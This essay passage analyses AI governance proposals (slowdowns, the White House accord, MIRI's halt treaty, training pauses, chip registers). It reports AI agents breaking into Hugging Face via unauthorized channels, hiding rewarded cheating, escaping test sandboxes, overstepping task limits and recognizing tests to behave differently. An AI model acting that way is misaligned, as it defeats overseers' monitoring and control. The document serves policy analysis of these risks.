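Amodei linked to the letter in September, when he called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that researchers could make good use of an extra year or two with current models. Of the three steps in his plan, Anthropic committed only to the first, which was to embed evaluators in each company with access like an employee's. The other two were coordination among companies in democratic countries and coordination between governments worldwide.

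OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the full plan and that Musk named no specific policy. Altman's promise shows that one company's commitment can prompt another's, but admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up its lead.

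Governments' responses were less encouraging. President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. In the model's terms, enmity between the two governments still appears high.

Critics also question Amodei's motives. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it, and Karpf does not want the industry to police itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that strict rules would protect Anthropic from new competitors. Fewer competitors would usually lower the risk in the model, so the same rule could both make the race safer and enrich the companies that support it.

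### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company for four layers of oversight:

1. Technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
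3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent board committee that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and does not set up a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it adds no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

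The accord could still affect companies' decisions, because a board that has received an auditor's written warning will find it harder to claim in a later lawsuit that it did not know about a danger. But breaking the accord itself carries no legal penalty, so *F* is zero and catching more violations does not increase *pF*.

An auditor with a large contract from the company it audits has a reason to keep that company happy. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and is paying it $1 billion over five years. A government could reduce such conflicts of interest by choosing the auditors itself, or by paying them from a fee on the whole industry.

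Companies have followed through on some of their promises. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The blogger thezvi welcomes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but says that the companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. When a promise is voluntary, the company decides how much access is enough.

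### From promises to law

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes them as follows:

1. Companies would assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally.
2. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Evaluators would work inside the companies.
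4. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

A company has less to lose from a long waiting period if a binding rule makes its competitors wait too. Anthropic has imposed a waiting period on itself, but Freedom Bunker reports that it lasts 14 days and exempts safety work. If a company leads by three months, waiting 90 days alone could erase its lead, while waiting 14 days would erase about a sixth of it. If every American competitor had to wait 90 days, their relative positions would barely change. Anthropic's choice of a short wait is consistent with this.

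Foreign competitors would not have to wait, and Amodei estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by at most 6 to 12 months. In the worst case, two 90-day delays could use up a six-month lead. The loss should be smaller than that, since companies could still improve their models in other ways during the wait. Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, which might give American companies more time but could also make China less willing to accept a similar limit.

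He also wants companies to remain liable under existing law when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new rules. He rejects the view that liability alone would be enough. Combining rules with liability is sensible, since a company that can still be sued has a reason to deal with dangers that regulators overlooked.

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, and fine the developer if it refuses.

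A maximum fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue. For a company with sales of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, and if the company saw a 20 per cent chance of such a fine, the expected cost would be $300 million. That is a good reason to run a $50 million test, but a much weaker reason to give up a lead worth several billion. If the EU provided a fifth of the company's sales, losing access to that market for two months would cost it more in revenue than the maximum fine.

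American states can also regulate developers, as Illinois is attempting to do with SB 315. A state rule deters companies less if they think Congress might override it. If a company saw an even chance of Congress doing so before the state could enforce a penalty, the expected penalty for breaking the rule would halve. Amodei says that federal law should set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

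Charlie Bullock, of the research organization LawAI, doubts that Anthropic will act on this. In a post quoted by Common Dreams, he wrote that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, which did not try to do what Amodei's essay describes. Common Dreams identifies it as an industry draft that would override certain state laws. The draft would also let the government block a dangerous model only if it threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock supports many of Amodei's proposals and says he would change his mind if Anthropic put serious effort into a strong bill. Anthropic's lobbying in 2027 will therefore be better evidence of its intentions than either essay.

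Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Andrew Yoon of the safety organization CivAI considers the waiting periods too short and argues that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models case by case, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They fear companies would continue developing AI dangerously with official approval.

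This is a problem for incentives as well as for control. Without measuring *s*, a regulator cannot set the right fine and an insurer cannot set the right premium. Licensing also fails if officials approve a model whose danger they do not understand. A limit on computing power or a fixed waiting period is easier to enforce, because inspectors can count chips and days. But either would reduce the danger only if it gave researchers enough time to learn how to make the next model safe.

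## Treating misaligned AI as dangerous by default and halting development

Amodei wants a year or two of slower progress, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the research institute MIRI, want nobody to build superintelligence until scientists understand AI far better than they do now. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence made with "anything remotely like current techniques" would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty based on this conclusion. It also comes from MIRI, so it is not independent support for the book's argument.

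### The argument for a halt

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Present training methods do not reliably give an AI system the goals its developers intend.
2. If a sufficiently capable system had other goals, people could not stop it.
3. People might not survive the first failure, so they could not learn from it.
4. Nobody should therefore build such a system yet.

The first premise rests on how developers make AI. They adjust billions or trillions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can reliably read a goal from those numbers or insert one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar provides energy, but humans then invented sweeteners that provide none. Scher and colleagues add that companies have not yet solved easier problems, such as jailbreaks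 and models that lie to their users.

An essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that the idea of misalignment is incoherent, because people call a model misaligned both when it obeys an order to make a bioweapon and when it disobeys an order not to hack a website. It adds that humans have no single set of values for a machine to share. This is a fair criticism of how loosely people use the word, but the premise requires only that developers cannot yet ensure that a very capable system will not try to take power from people. That claim does not depend on a complete theory of human values.

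Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply to the second premise is that society will meet many smaller problems before a fatal one and will respond to each, as it did to the hole in the ozone layer. He doubts that institutions could keep up if capabilities jumped. Experts can misjudge such jumps badly. Admiral William Leahy, for example, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. The reply also fails if a misaligned system behaves well while people can still shut it down, because the smaller problems would then give no warning. The reply is much stronger if progress is gradual and weaker systems misbehave openly.

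Yudkowsky and Soares support the third premise by comparing superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs after launch. The Breakthrough Journal essay objects that most stories of extinction are speculative. It cites a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. A disaster that large could easily pass Bostrom's threshold for devastation, so the objection does not show that AI is safe. But it weakens the case for a halt, because survivors who still controlled their machines could learn from the disaster. Scher and colleagues accept that humanity would probably survive most misuse of AI, but their argument depends on systems that take control permanently.

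Someone who accepts all three premises might still reject the conclusion and argue that a short pause would be enough, because AI could do the alignment research itself. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if companies had a detailed plan and became much more careful. But early human-level systems might be unable to solve alignment quickly, and developers would have to rely on systems whose alignment was in doubt.

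Others would pause later, when researchers have more dangerous models to study. Amodei similarly says that a slowdown in 2023 would have taught researchers little. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments have to control the computers that can run it as well as the much larger clusters that can train it.

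Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction, but Scher and colleagues think a 10 per cent chance would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least that chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, assuming AI comes to outperform people at every task. These estimates are opinions about something that has never happened. A 10 per cent chance is easier to accept than a prediction of extinction, but it also makes the drawbacks of a halt matter more.

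### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-known evidence for the first premise. According to OpenAI, an internal research model that the company never meant to release was mainly responsible. OpenAI had begun training it and several others in May and June using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for achieving particular results. In many of the training environments, the company had not enabled internet access or communication between agents.

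In August, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, published its investigation, which found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized channel and about 700 had taken part in the break-in. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives the same figures. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test scored them, not to steal the answers. An article in DT Next says the attackers had roamed the internet unnoticed for days. In it, Soares calls the attack "GPT's first felony" and says nobody has yet worked out how to make AI care about humanity.

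The Breakthrough Journal essay offers a less alarming explanation. Training had rewarded cheating that nobody detected, so the agents learned to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and an almost unlimited computing budget, put them in a poorly secured test environment, and switched off safeguards that it uses in commercial products. The essay finds no sign that the agents had a will of their own, and no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in any released model with reasonable safeguards.

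The two accounts disagree more about terminology than about the facts. If training mistakenly rewarded cheating, it produced behaviour that OpenAI did not intend, as the first premise predicts. The argument for a halt concerns development, so it also matters little that the model was unreleased. But the sceptics are right that behaviour under extreme test conditions is a poor guide to normal use. The break-in is also weak evidence for the other two premises. The agents escaped from one company's test, but people stopped them and the victim recovered. People who think better training will fix misalignment could have expected an incident like this, and so could people who think nothing will.

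### Why the Type-0 label disappears

If a developer launches a deadly system it believes is safe, that is a Type-0 risk only as long as even coordinated actors would misjudge the danger. If Yudkowsky and Soares persuaded every developer and government of the danger, the risk would no longer be Type-0. Someone might still build the system for fear of a rival, but that would be a Type-2a risk, as with a known risk of atmospheric ignition.

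This makes the label a poor guide for people deciding whether to launch a system, because they can apply it to somebody else's mistake, or to their own in hindsight, but not to a choice they are about to make. A company that sincerely described its own system as a Type-0 risk would be admitting that it should not launch. If it launched anyway, the cause would be rivalry or greed.

Warnings also persuade some developers and not others. Suppose five developers can build a superintelligence, and warnings reduce each one's chance of going ahead from 100 per cent to 20 per cent. If they decide independently, there is still a 67 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. Most of the danger remains until the developers who accept the warning can stop those who do not.

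Risk assessment can reveal a hidden danger only if the tests work. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new system is misaligned. If a test catches 80 per cent of misaligned systems and raises no false alarms, a system that passes has about a 2 per cent chance of being misaligned. If misaligned systems can recognize the test and behave well during it, and the test therefore catches only 20 per cent of them, the chance is about 8 per cent. If the test result led developers to believe the first figure when the second was true, they would be making a typical Type-0 mistake.

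One cautious developer achieves little if careless ones follow. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. Bostrom allows that such a delay can still prevent disaster if the world uses the time to stabilize itself by other means. Six months would allow some tests but would hardly be long enough to negotiate and enforce a treaty.

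The advantage of a collective halt is that it stops a whole class of systems, including those whose dangers nobody has noticed. Governments would only have to believe that some of these systems are likely to be deadly. They would then need the remedy for a Type-2a vulnerability, which is an authority or agreement that can hold back even a state that wants to go ahead.

### Three kinds of pause

| | Conditional pause | Capability ceiling | Indefinite ban |
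|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | An incident or a worrying test result | A model reaching an agreed level | The decision that nobody can yet build such systems safely |
| Who stops | Usually one developer | Every developer that has agreed | Everyone |
| When it ends | When the developer is satisfied | When developers meet agreed safety targets | When governments agree that the danger has passed, which may take decades |
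| Main weakness | The developer judges itself | Capability is hard to measure | It may fail, or never end |

OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on any system that it cannot sufficiently safeguard. In August 2026 it announced the first of two pauses. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its monitoring and containment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned training runs remained on hold, while smaller runs, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August.

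OpenAI said that it had "incurred great cost". As one measure of this, Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports the company's estimate that monitoring a model takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running it. Liu also reports doubts among internet users, who said that outsiders could not check whether the company had met its own standards. Some suspected a marketing ploy, or an excuse that other laboratories might copy when a training run went badly. Nobody outside the company can rule this out, though publicizing its own failures of containment seems unlikely to attract customers.

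The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training gained limited access to the outside world. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the monitoring worked this time, raising an alert within 15 minutes that reached human reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI decided not to restart the affected run. It also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their internal use with tools, but kept ChatGPT and its other public services running.

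OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet, according to the company's account quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company fixed the weaknesses the agents found, and said that none had offered an easy way to get out undetected by its monitors.

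METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had separately reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified this. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's word that it was safe to resume training.

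In September, OpenAI also shelved the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor in safety tests and had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks. But it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

Anthropic paused without an incident prompting it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next flagship model's pre-training, the stage at which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following them (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)). Smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time. Amodei said Anthropic would extend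 the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) describes pressure from investors to keep releasing models. Anthropic had listed its shares 11 days before the announcement. Its delay, like OpenAI's pauses, shows that a company can stop some work for days or weeks and stay in business. These cases don't show whether a company would stop for years, or continue to hold back after a rival had overtaken it.

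A capability ceiling would apply to several companies at once. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a common limit and on what they must demonstrate before passing it. One example is a new way to monitor models that does not rely on reading their reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have since suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, but neither proposal commits any company to stop development.

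It is hard to know where to set the ceiling. Pachocki suggests perplexity as one measure, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.5. Pachocki expects that new capabilities may appear when the logarithm reaches 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but says he does not know what they would be.

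Companies would get different numbers because they use different data. Later training can also make a model much more capable without changing the perplexity measured in the first stage. Exame reports that Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures. Even a perfect measure of capability would not show where the danger starts, so a ceiling would have to leave a wide margin.

An indefinite ban avoids this problem by setting the limit far below anything known to be dangerous. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe. Such a ban has no end date but is not meant to be permanent.

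### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Their draft agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would treat any unauthorized project that broke its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent. The limits on training count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

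| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Training an existing model further with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Training above 10²² operations but within these limits | Needs approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Unrestricted |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Only in a monitored facility |
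| Research that makes general AI more capable, or evasion easier | Prohibited |
| Using existing AI, or building specialized systems such as self-driving cars | Permitted, with checks on large clusters |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed maximum. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their theoretical top speed, they would need about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and four years to perform 10²⁴, so a group small enough to avoid monitoring could exceed the maximum only very slowly. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses that experts would have to revise.

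The United States and China would form an executive council, which could later admit other states. The council could act only by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. If delay would be dangerous, the head of that body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

States outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If one of them tried to build a superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project. This disruption would resemble the sabotage in MAIM, except that a coalition would act under agreed rules and its members would have halted their own development too.

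The council could lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had several years of success and agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. It would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, cautious project under worldwide monitoring. Scher and colleagues admit that no government is ready to accept all this. They propose starting with measures that build confidence and adding the restrictions in stages.

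### What a long halt would cost

A halt would delay whatever good a superintelligence could do. In the earlier example, someone who cared only about people alive today, and was certain that advanced AI would prevent nearly all deaths, would wait about 16 months to avoid a 1 per cent risk of extinction and about 13 years to avoid a 10 per cent risk. If they saw only a one-in-four chance of that benefit, they would wait about 53 years to avoid the 10 per cent risk. Anyone who thinks the risk is near 100 per cent would wait much longer.

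The draft agreement would reduce this loss by leaving existing and specialized systems in use. Medical research, for instance, could continue with today's models. The remaining loss would be the difference between what those systems can achieve and what a superintelligence could, and nobody knows how large that is.

Another worry is that computing power and better methods would accumulate during the halt, so that progress would leap ahead when it ended. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. They cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² after about four years, and the small cluster described above could train it in two weeks. A single discovery can also cut the requirement suddenly. The transformer,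 the design behind today's language models, may have reduced it by a factor of about seven.

Restricting research would slow this down, but the existing chips would remain. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state might break the agreement and use its chips before others could respond. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would lose the AI services they already have. A less drastic precaution would be to end the halt gradually, testing new models before each small increase in the training limit. This would prevent a sudden leap in capabilities only while every major developer obeyed.

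States might also cheat on a halt. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea built them after leaving. The world has survived those failures, but if the argument for a halt is right, one secret superintelligence could be fatal. Suppose that an open race carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction and that a secret project, being more reckless, carries a 50 per cent risk. The halt then lowers the total risk only if the chance of a successful secret project is below 20 per cent. If an open race were 90 per cent likely to end in extinction, even a halt that usually failed would be an improvement. People who disagree about whether a treaty is worthwhile may therefore agree about how many states would cheat and disagree only about how dangerous the race is.

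Bostrom's objection about permanent stagnation applies less to a ban on one kind of AI than to a halt to all technological development, since medicine, energy and most computing could still advance. But if much of what humanity could eventually achieve requires superintelligence, a permanent ban would prevent it.

The draft's conditions for ending the halt could make it permanent. Researchers would need a record of solving alignment problems, but the most important problems may appear only in systems too capable to build legally. If so, researchers could not gather the evidence to justify lifting the ban while it was in force. The council also acts only by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place alone, whether from honest doubt or self-interest. A fixed expiry date would prevent a permanent ban, but it would give developers years to prepare for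 a race on the day the ban ended.

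## Building governance capacity before a dangerous capability arrives

A halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose would need inspectors, a list of the world's advanced chips, and officials with the legal power to act within days. Other remedies for AI risks need some of the same things. Governments must therefore decide whether to put these in place now or wait until a particular danger is obvious.

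### The argument from timing

Bostrom considers the case for waiting, which is that the world can take the necessary steps once a vulnerability comes clearly into view. This works only if there is enough time between the warning and the disaster. Let *B* be the time it takes to build a capacity, including the time to agree on it. Let *W* be the time between a clear warning and the latest moment at which the capacity could still prevent the harm. Governments have to start before the warning whenever

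*B* > *W*

and they have to start at least *B* − *W* before it.

*B* is long for a treaty inspectorate. Governments must explain why they need the treaty, answer objections, negotiate the terms and set up the institution. Bostrom adds that by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating over intermediate-range missiles in 1981, signed a treaty in 1987 and started inspections in 1988. If an AI inspectorate took five years to set up and the warning came one year before the harm, governments would have to start four years before the warning.

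An emergency order to shut down an AI system might take five days to write and carry out, so a government that would get 30 days' warning could wait for the warning before writing it. But this assumes that a law already allows the order, that officials know which data centres run the system, and that the company knows how to shut it down. If the legislature needed a year to pass the law, *B* would be more than a year. The law and the information therefore have to be in place before the warning.

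Political hesitation also adds to *B*. Officials may have needed only days to write the US ban on Mythos, but it came roughly two months after Anthropic announced the model. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that the government had set up a voluntary review process less than two weeks before the ban.

Nobody knows *W* in advance. Suppose warning times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of two years. The probability that a capacity is ready in time is then e^(−*B*/2), with *B* in years. This is 14 per cent for a capacity that takes four years to build and 99 per cent for one that takes a week. If governments had finished three of the four years' work before the warning, the probability would be 61 per cent, so even an unfinished project can be valuable.

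### Why the warning time can be negative

*W* is negative if protection has to be in place before the danger is clear to everyone. Bostrom says this could happen because people deny the danger, or because those who understand it can't explain it widely without revealing how to cause the harm. He imagines a laboratory publishing a result and a blogger soon explaining how anyone could use it for mass destruction. If an attacker struck ten days after the post and governments took 20 days to accept that the blogger was right, *W* would be minus ten days.

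A third reason to build capacity early is that AI systems can recognize when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this point in a lecture that Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. A dangerous system could pass every test, so the first clear evidence of danger might come only after people had lost control of it.

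A warning can also be clear only to specialists. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano described October's surge of AI results in mathematics as "an extremely alarming warning shot" for many people. He thinks research on AI itself could speed up in the same way. Governments, understandably, did not treat the new theorems as an emergency.

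### Building a capacity without using it

Bostrom suggests that a society could build powerful surveillance and policing systems in advance and use them little at first. The society would then be able to stop attackers without living under constant surveillance. He admits that a system on standby still has some of the disadvantages of one in use, including the danger of misuse.

The same distinction applies to AI. A register of data centres does not stop anyone from training a model, and a government can have the power to suspend training and not use it for years. So someone who opposes a halt today could still support preparing for one. The table lists six kinds of capacity, with verification divided between inspectors and chips. The time for chip meters comes from a published estimate, and the other times are rough judgments.

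| Capacity | In place in late 2026 | Only proposed | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of large clusters | Private lists; reports to the EU on large models | A worldwide register that inspectors check | Months for a first list, years for a reliable one |
| On-site verification | No international AI inspectorate | Inspectors with constant access to data centres | Years, mostly for negotiation |
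| Chip-based verification | Counters that were not designed to resist tampering | Secure meters, licences and off-switches | 5½ to 8 years |
| Incident reporting | Duties in the EU and California; a US–China channel still being set up | Shared monitoring with crisis procedures | Months |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators at Anthropic, with limited access | A legal duty for every leading developer | Months at one company, longer for a law |
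| Emergency powers | EU powers to restrict a model; improvised action in the US | A clear US power to block unsafe models | Days to use, perhaps a year or more to legislate |
| Trigger conditions | Separate thresholds at most leading companies | Common thresholds that oblige governments to act | Months to draft, perhaps years to agree |

### Registers and the search for hidden chips

A 2023 executive order required US cloud companies to report clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had very fast networks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the order still showed such reporting to be practical, although nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies wanted to cheat. A cluster of that size contains roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, whereas the MIRI draft would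 require monitoring for any cluster with more than 16. A register built for one purpose could therefore omit nearly all the clusters that matter for another.

The research organization Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to compile a partial list of where advanced AI chips are and who owns them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch located facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips, and identified the companies that own 15.7 million of them. Epoch looked only for large facilities and used public sources, so governments with legal powers could find many more. But hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

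Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include a register of chip locations. They divide enforcement into three tasks:

1. Stop monitored data centres from breaking the rules.
2. Make sure that newly made chips go only to monitored data centres.
3. Find the chips that are already hidden.

They expect monitoring to remain technically feasible even if dangerous training eventually needs far fewer chips, because inspectors who doubt what a data centre is doing can cut its power. They think governments can also track new chips, since few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the necessary memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

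The search for hidden chips fails first. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, training that takes 100,000 chips today would fit into a 10,000-chip facility in about two years. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, not whether China or the United States would let the inspectors in.

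This gives governments a reason to start a register early, even if they never sign a treaty. Once they track every new chip, they have to search only for those made before tracking began, and that number grows each month they wait. Suppose inspectors found all but 1 per cent of today's chips, leaving about 200,000 hidden. If each ran at half an H100's top speed, together they could do 10²⁴ operations, the MIRI draft's limit for a new model, in under three hours.

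### Verifying what the chips are doing

Ansari rates 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI by how close they are to working. The most mature provide only coarse information. Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but do not cover computers that a developer owns. Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster, but not whether it is training an AI model or simulating the climate. Software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative settings, but researchers have not systematically tested it against people who disguise their work.

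The methods a treaty would need most are the least mature. An on-chip meter would count the operations a chip performs, and some designs would stop the chip when it reached a limit. Current chips already have counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would need 18 months to 4 years of development and another 4 years to spread widely. If chipmakers started at the end of 2026, the meters would come into general use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips without meters.

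Ansari argues that the meters do not have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can see when somebody has tried to tamper with them. Nuclear inspectors put seals on containers for the same reason. Such meters are easier to build, but they give governments evidence of cheating without preventing it.

Other researchers are trying to avoid the wait for new chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence where a data centre connects to the outside world, without requiring a processor that both sides trust. The method would help inspectors check a declared cluster, but it does not detect undeclared ones.

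Controlling chips would also leave people free to find better training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore studies how governments could check compliance with limits on research. Inspectors currently have two advantages: researchers need a lot of computing power to test their ideas, and few people can advance the field. The second advantage would shrink if AI systems took over much of the research.

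In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a less flexible method, in which factories would stop making chips that can train advanced models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, this would support a pause of perhaps ten years. Nobody could reverse such a pause quickly, which makes it harder to break but unsuitable as a power held in reserve. Governments would still have to control the training chips that already exist.

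### Reports, evaluators and emergency powers

Incident reporting is one of the quickest capacities to build, because companies already know when something has gone wrong. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that without a legal duty to report, executives who learned that their company's next model had dangerous biological abilities might keep quiet if they expected an unpredictable reaction from the government. Officials would then lose time they could have spent on defences.

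Embedded evaluators can also start quickly, as Anthropic's did within three months of its promise. In an emergency, they would already know the company's staff and systems, while an outside inspector might need weeks to learn which records to trust.

The American response to Mythos shows what can happen without prepared emergency powers. Leicht and Phillips-Robins criticize its unknown standards and disputed legal authority. One senior official suggested requiring developers to prove that each model was safe, as drug companies must for a new medicine. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that if civilian agencies lack expertise, intelligence agencies and the military may take over, bringing more secrecy and a preference for central control. They recommend expanding the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main centre of AI expertise, and preparing tests for open-weight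 models now.

A government also has to convince people that its emergency order is legitimate. Christiano warned in Toronto that an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and spread confusion. People might not know whether they were seeing a dangerous AI or a government abusing its powers. If the government had published the rules for a shutdown beforehand, people could at least check whether it was following them.

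Trigger conditions are agreed facts that require a particular response, so that nobody has to argue about the principle during a crisis. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) borrows the idea from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out routine inspections and can ask for special ones. For AI, it proposes four triggers for closer scrutiny:

- patterns of computer use that do not match what a developer declared;
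- credible reports from outsiders that someone is breaking the rules;
- a missed compliance report;
- a training run above an internationally agreed size.

None of these requires proof that a model is dangerous, which would be much harder to get. Companies currently choose their own triggers. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) notes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but there is no common benchmark.

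A trigger achieves little if nobody can enforce the response. In 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection in North Korea after finding discrepancies in the country's nuclear declarations. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The trigger gave other governments an early warning but no way to stop the weapons programme.

### Christiano's case for slowing down now

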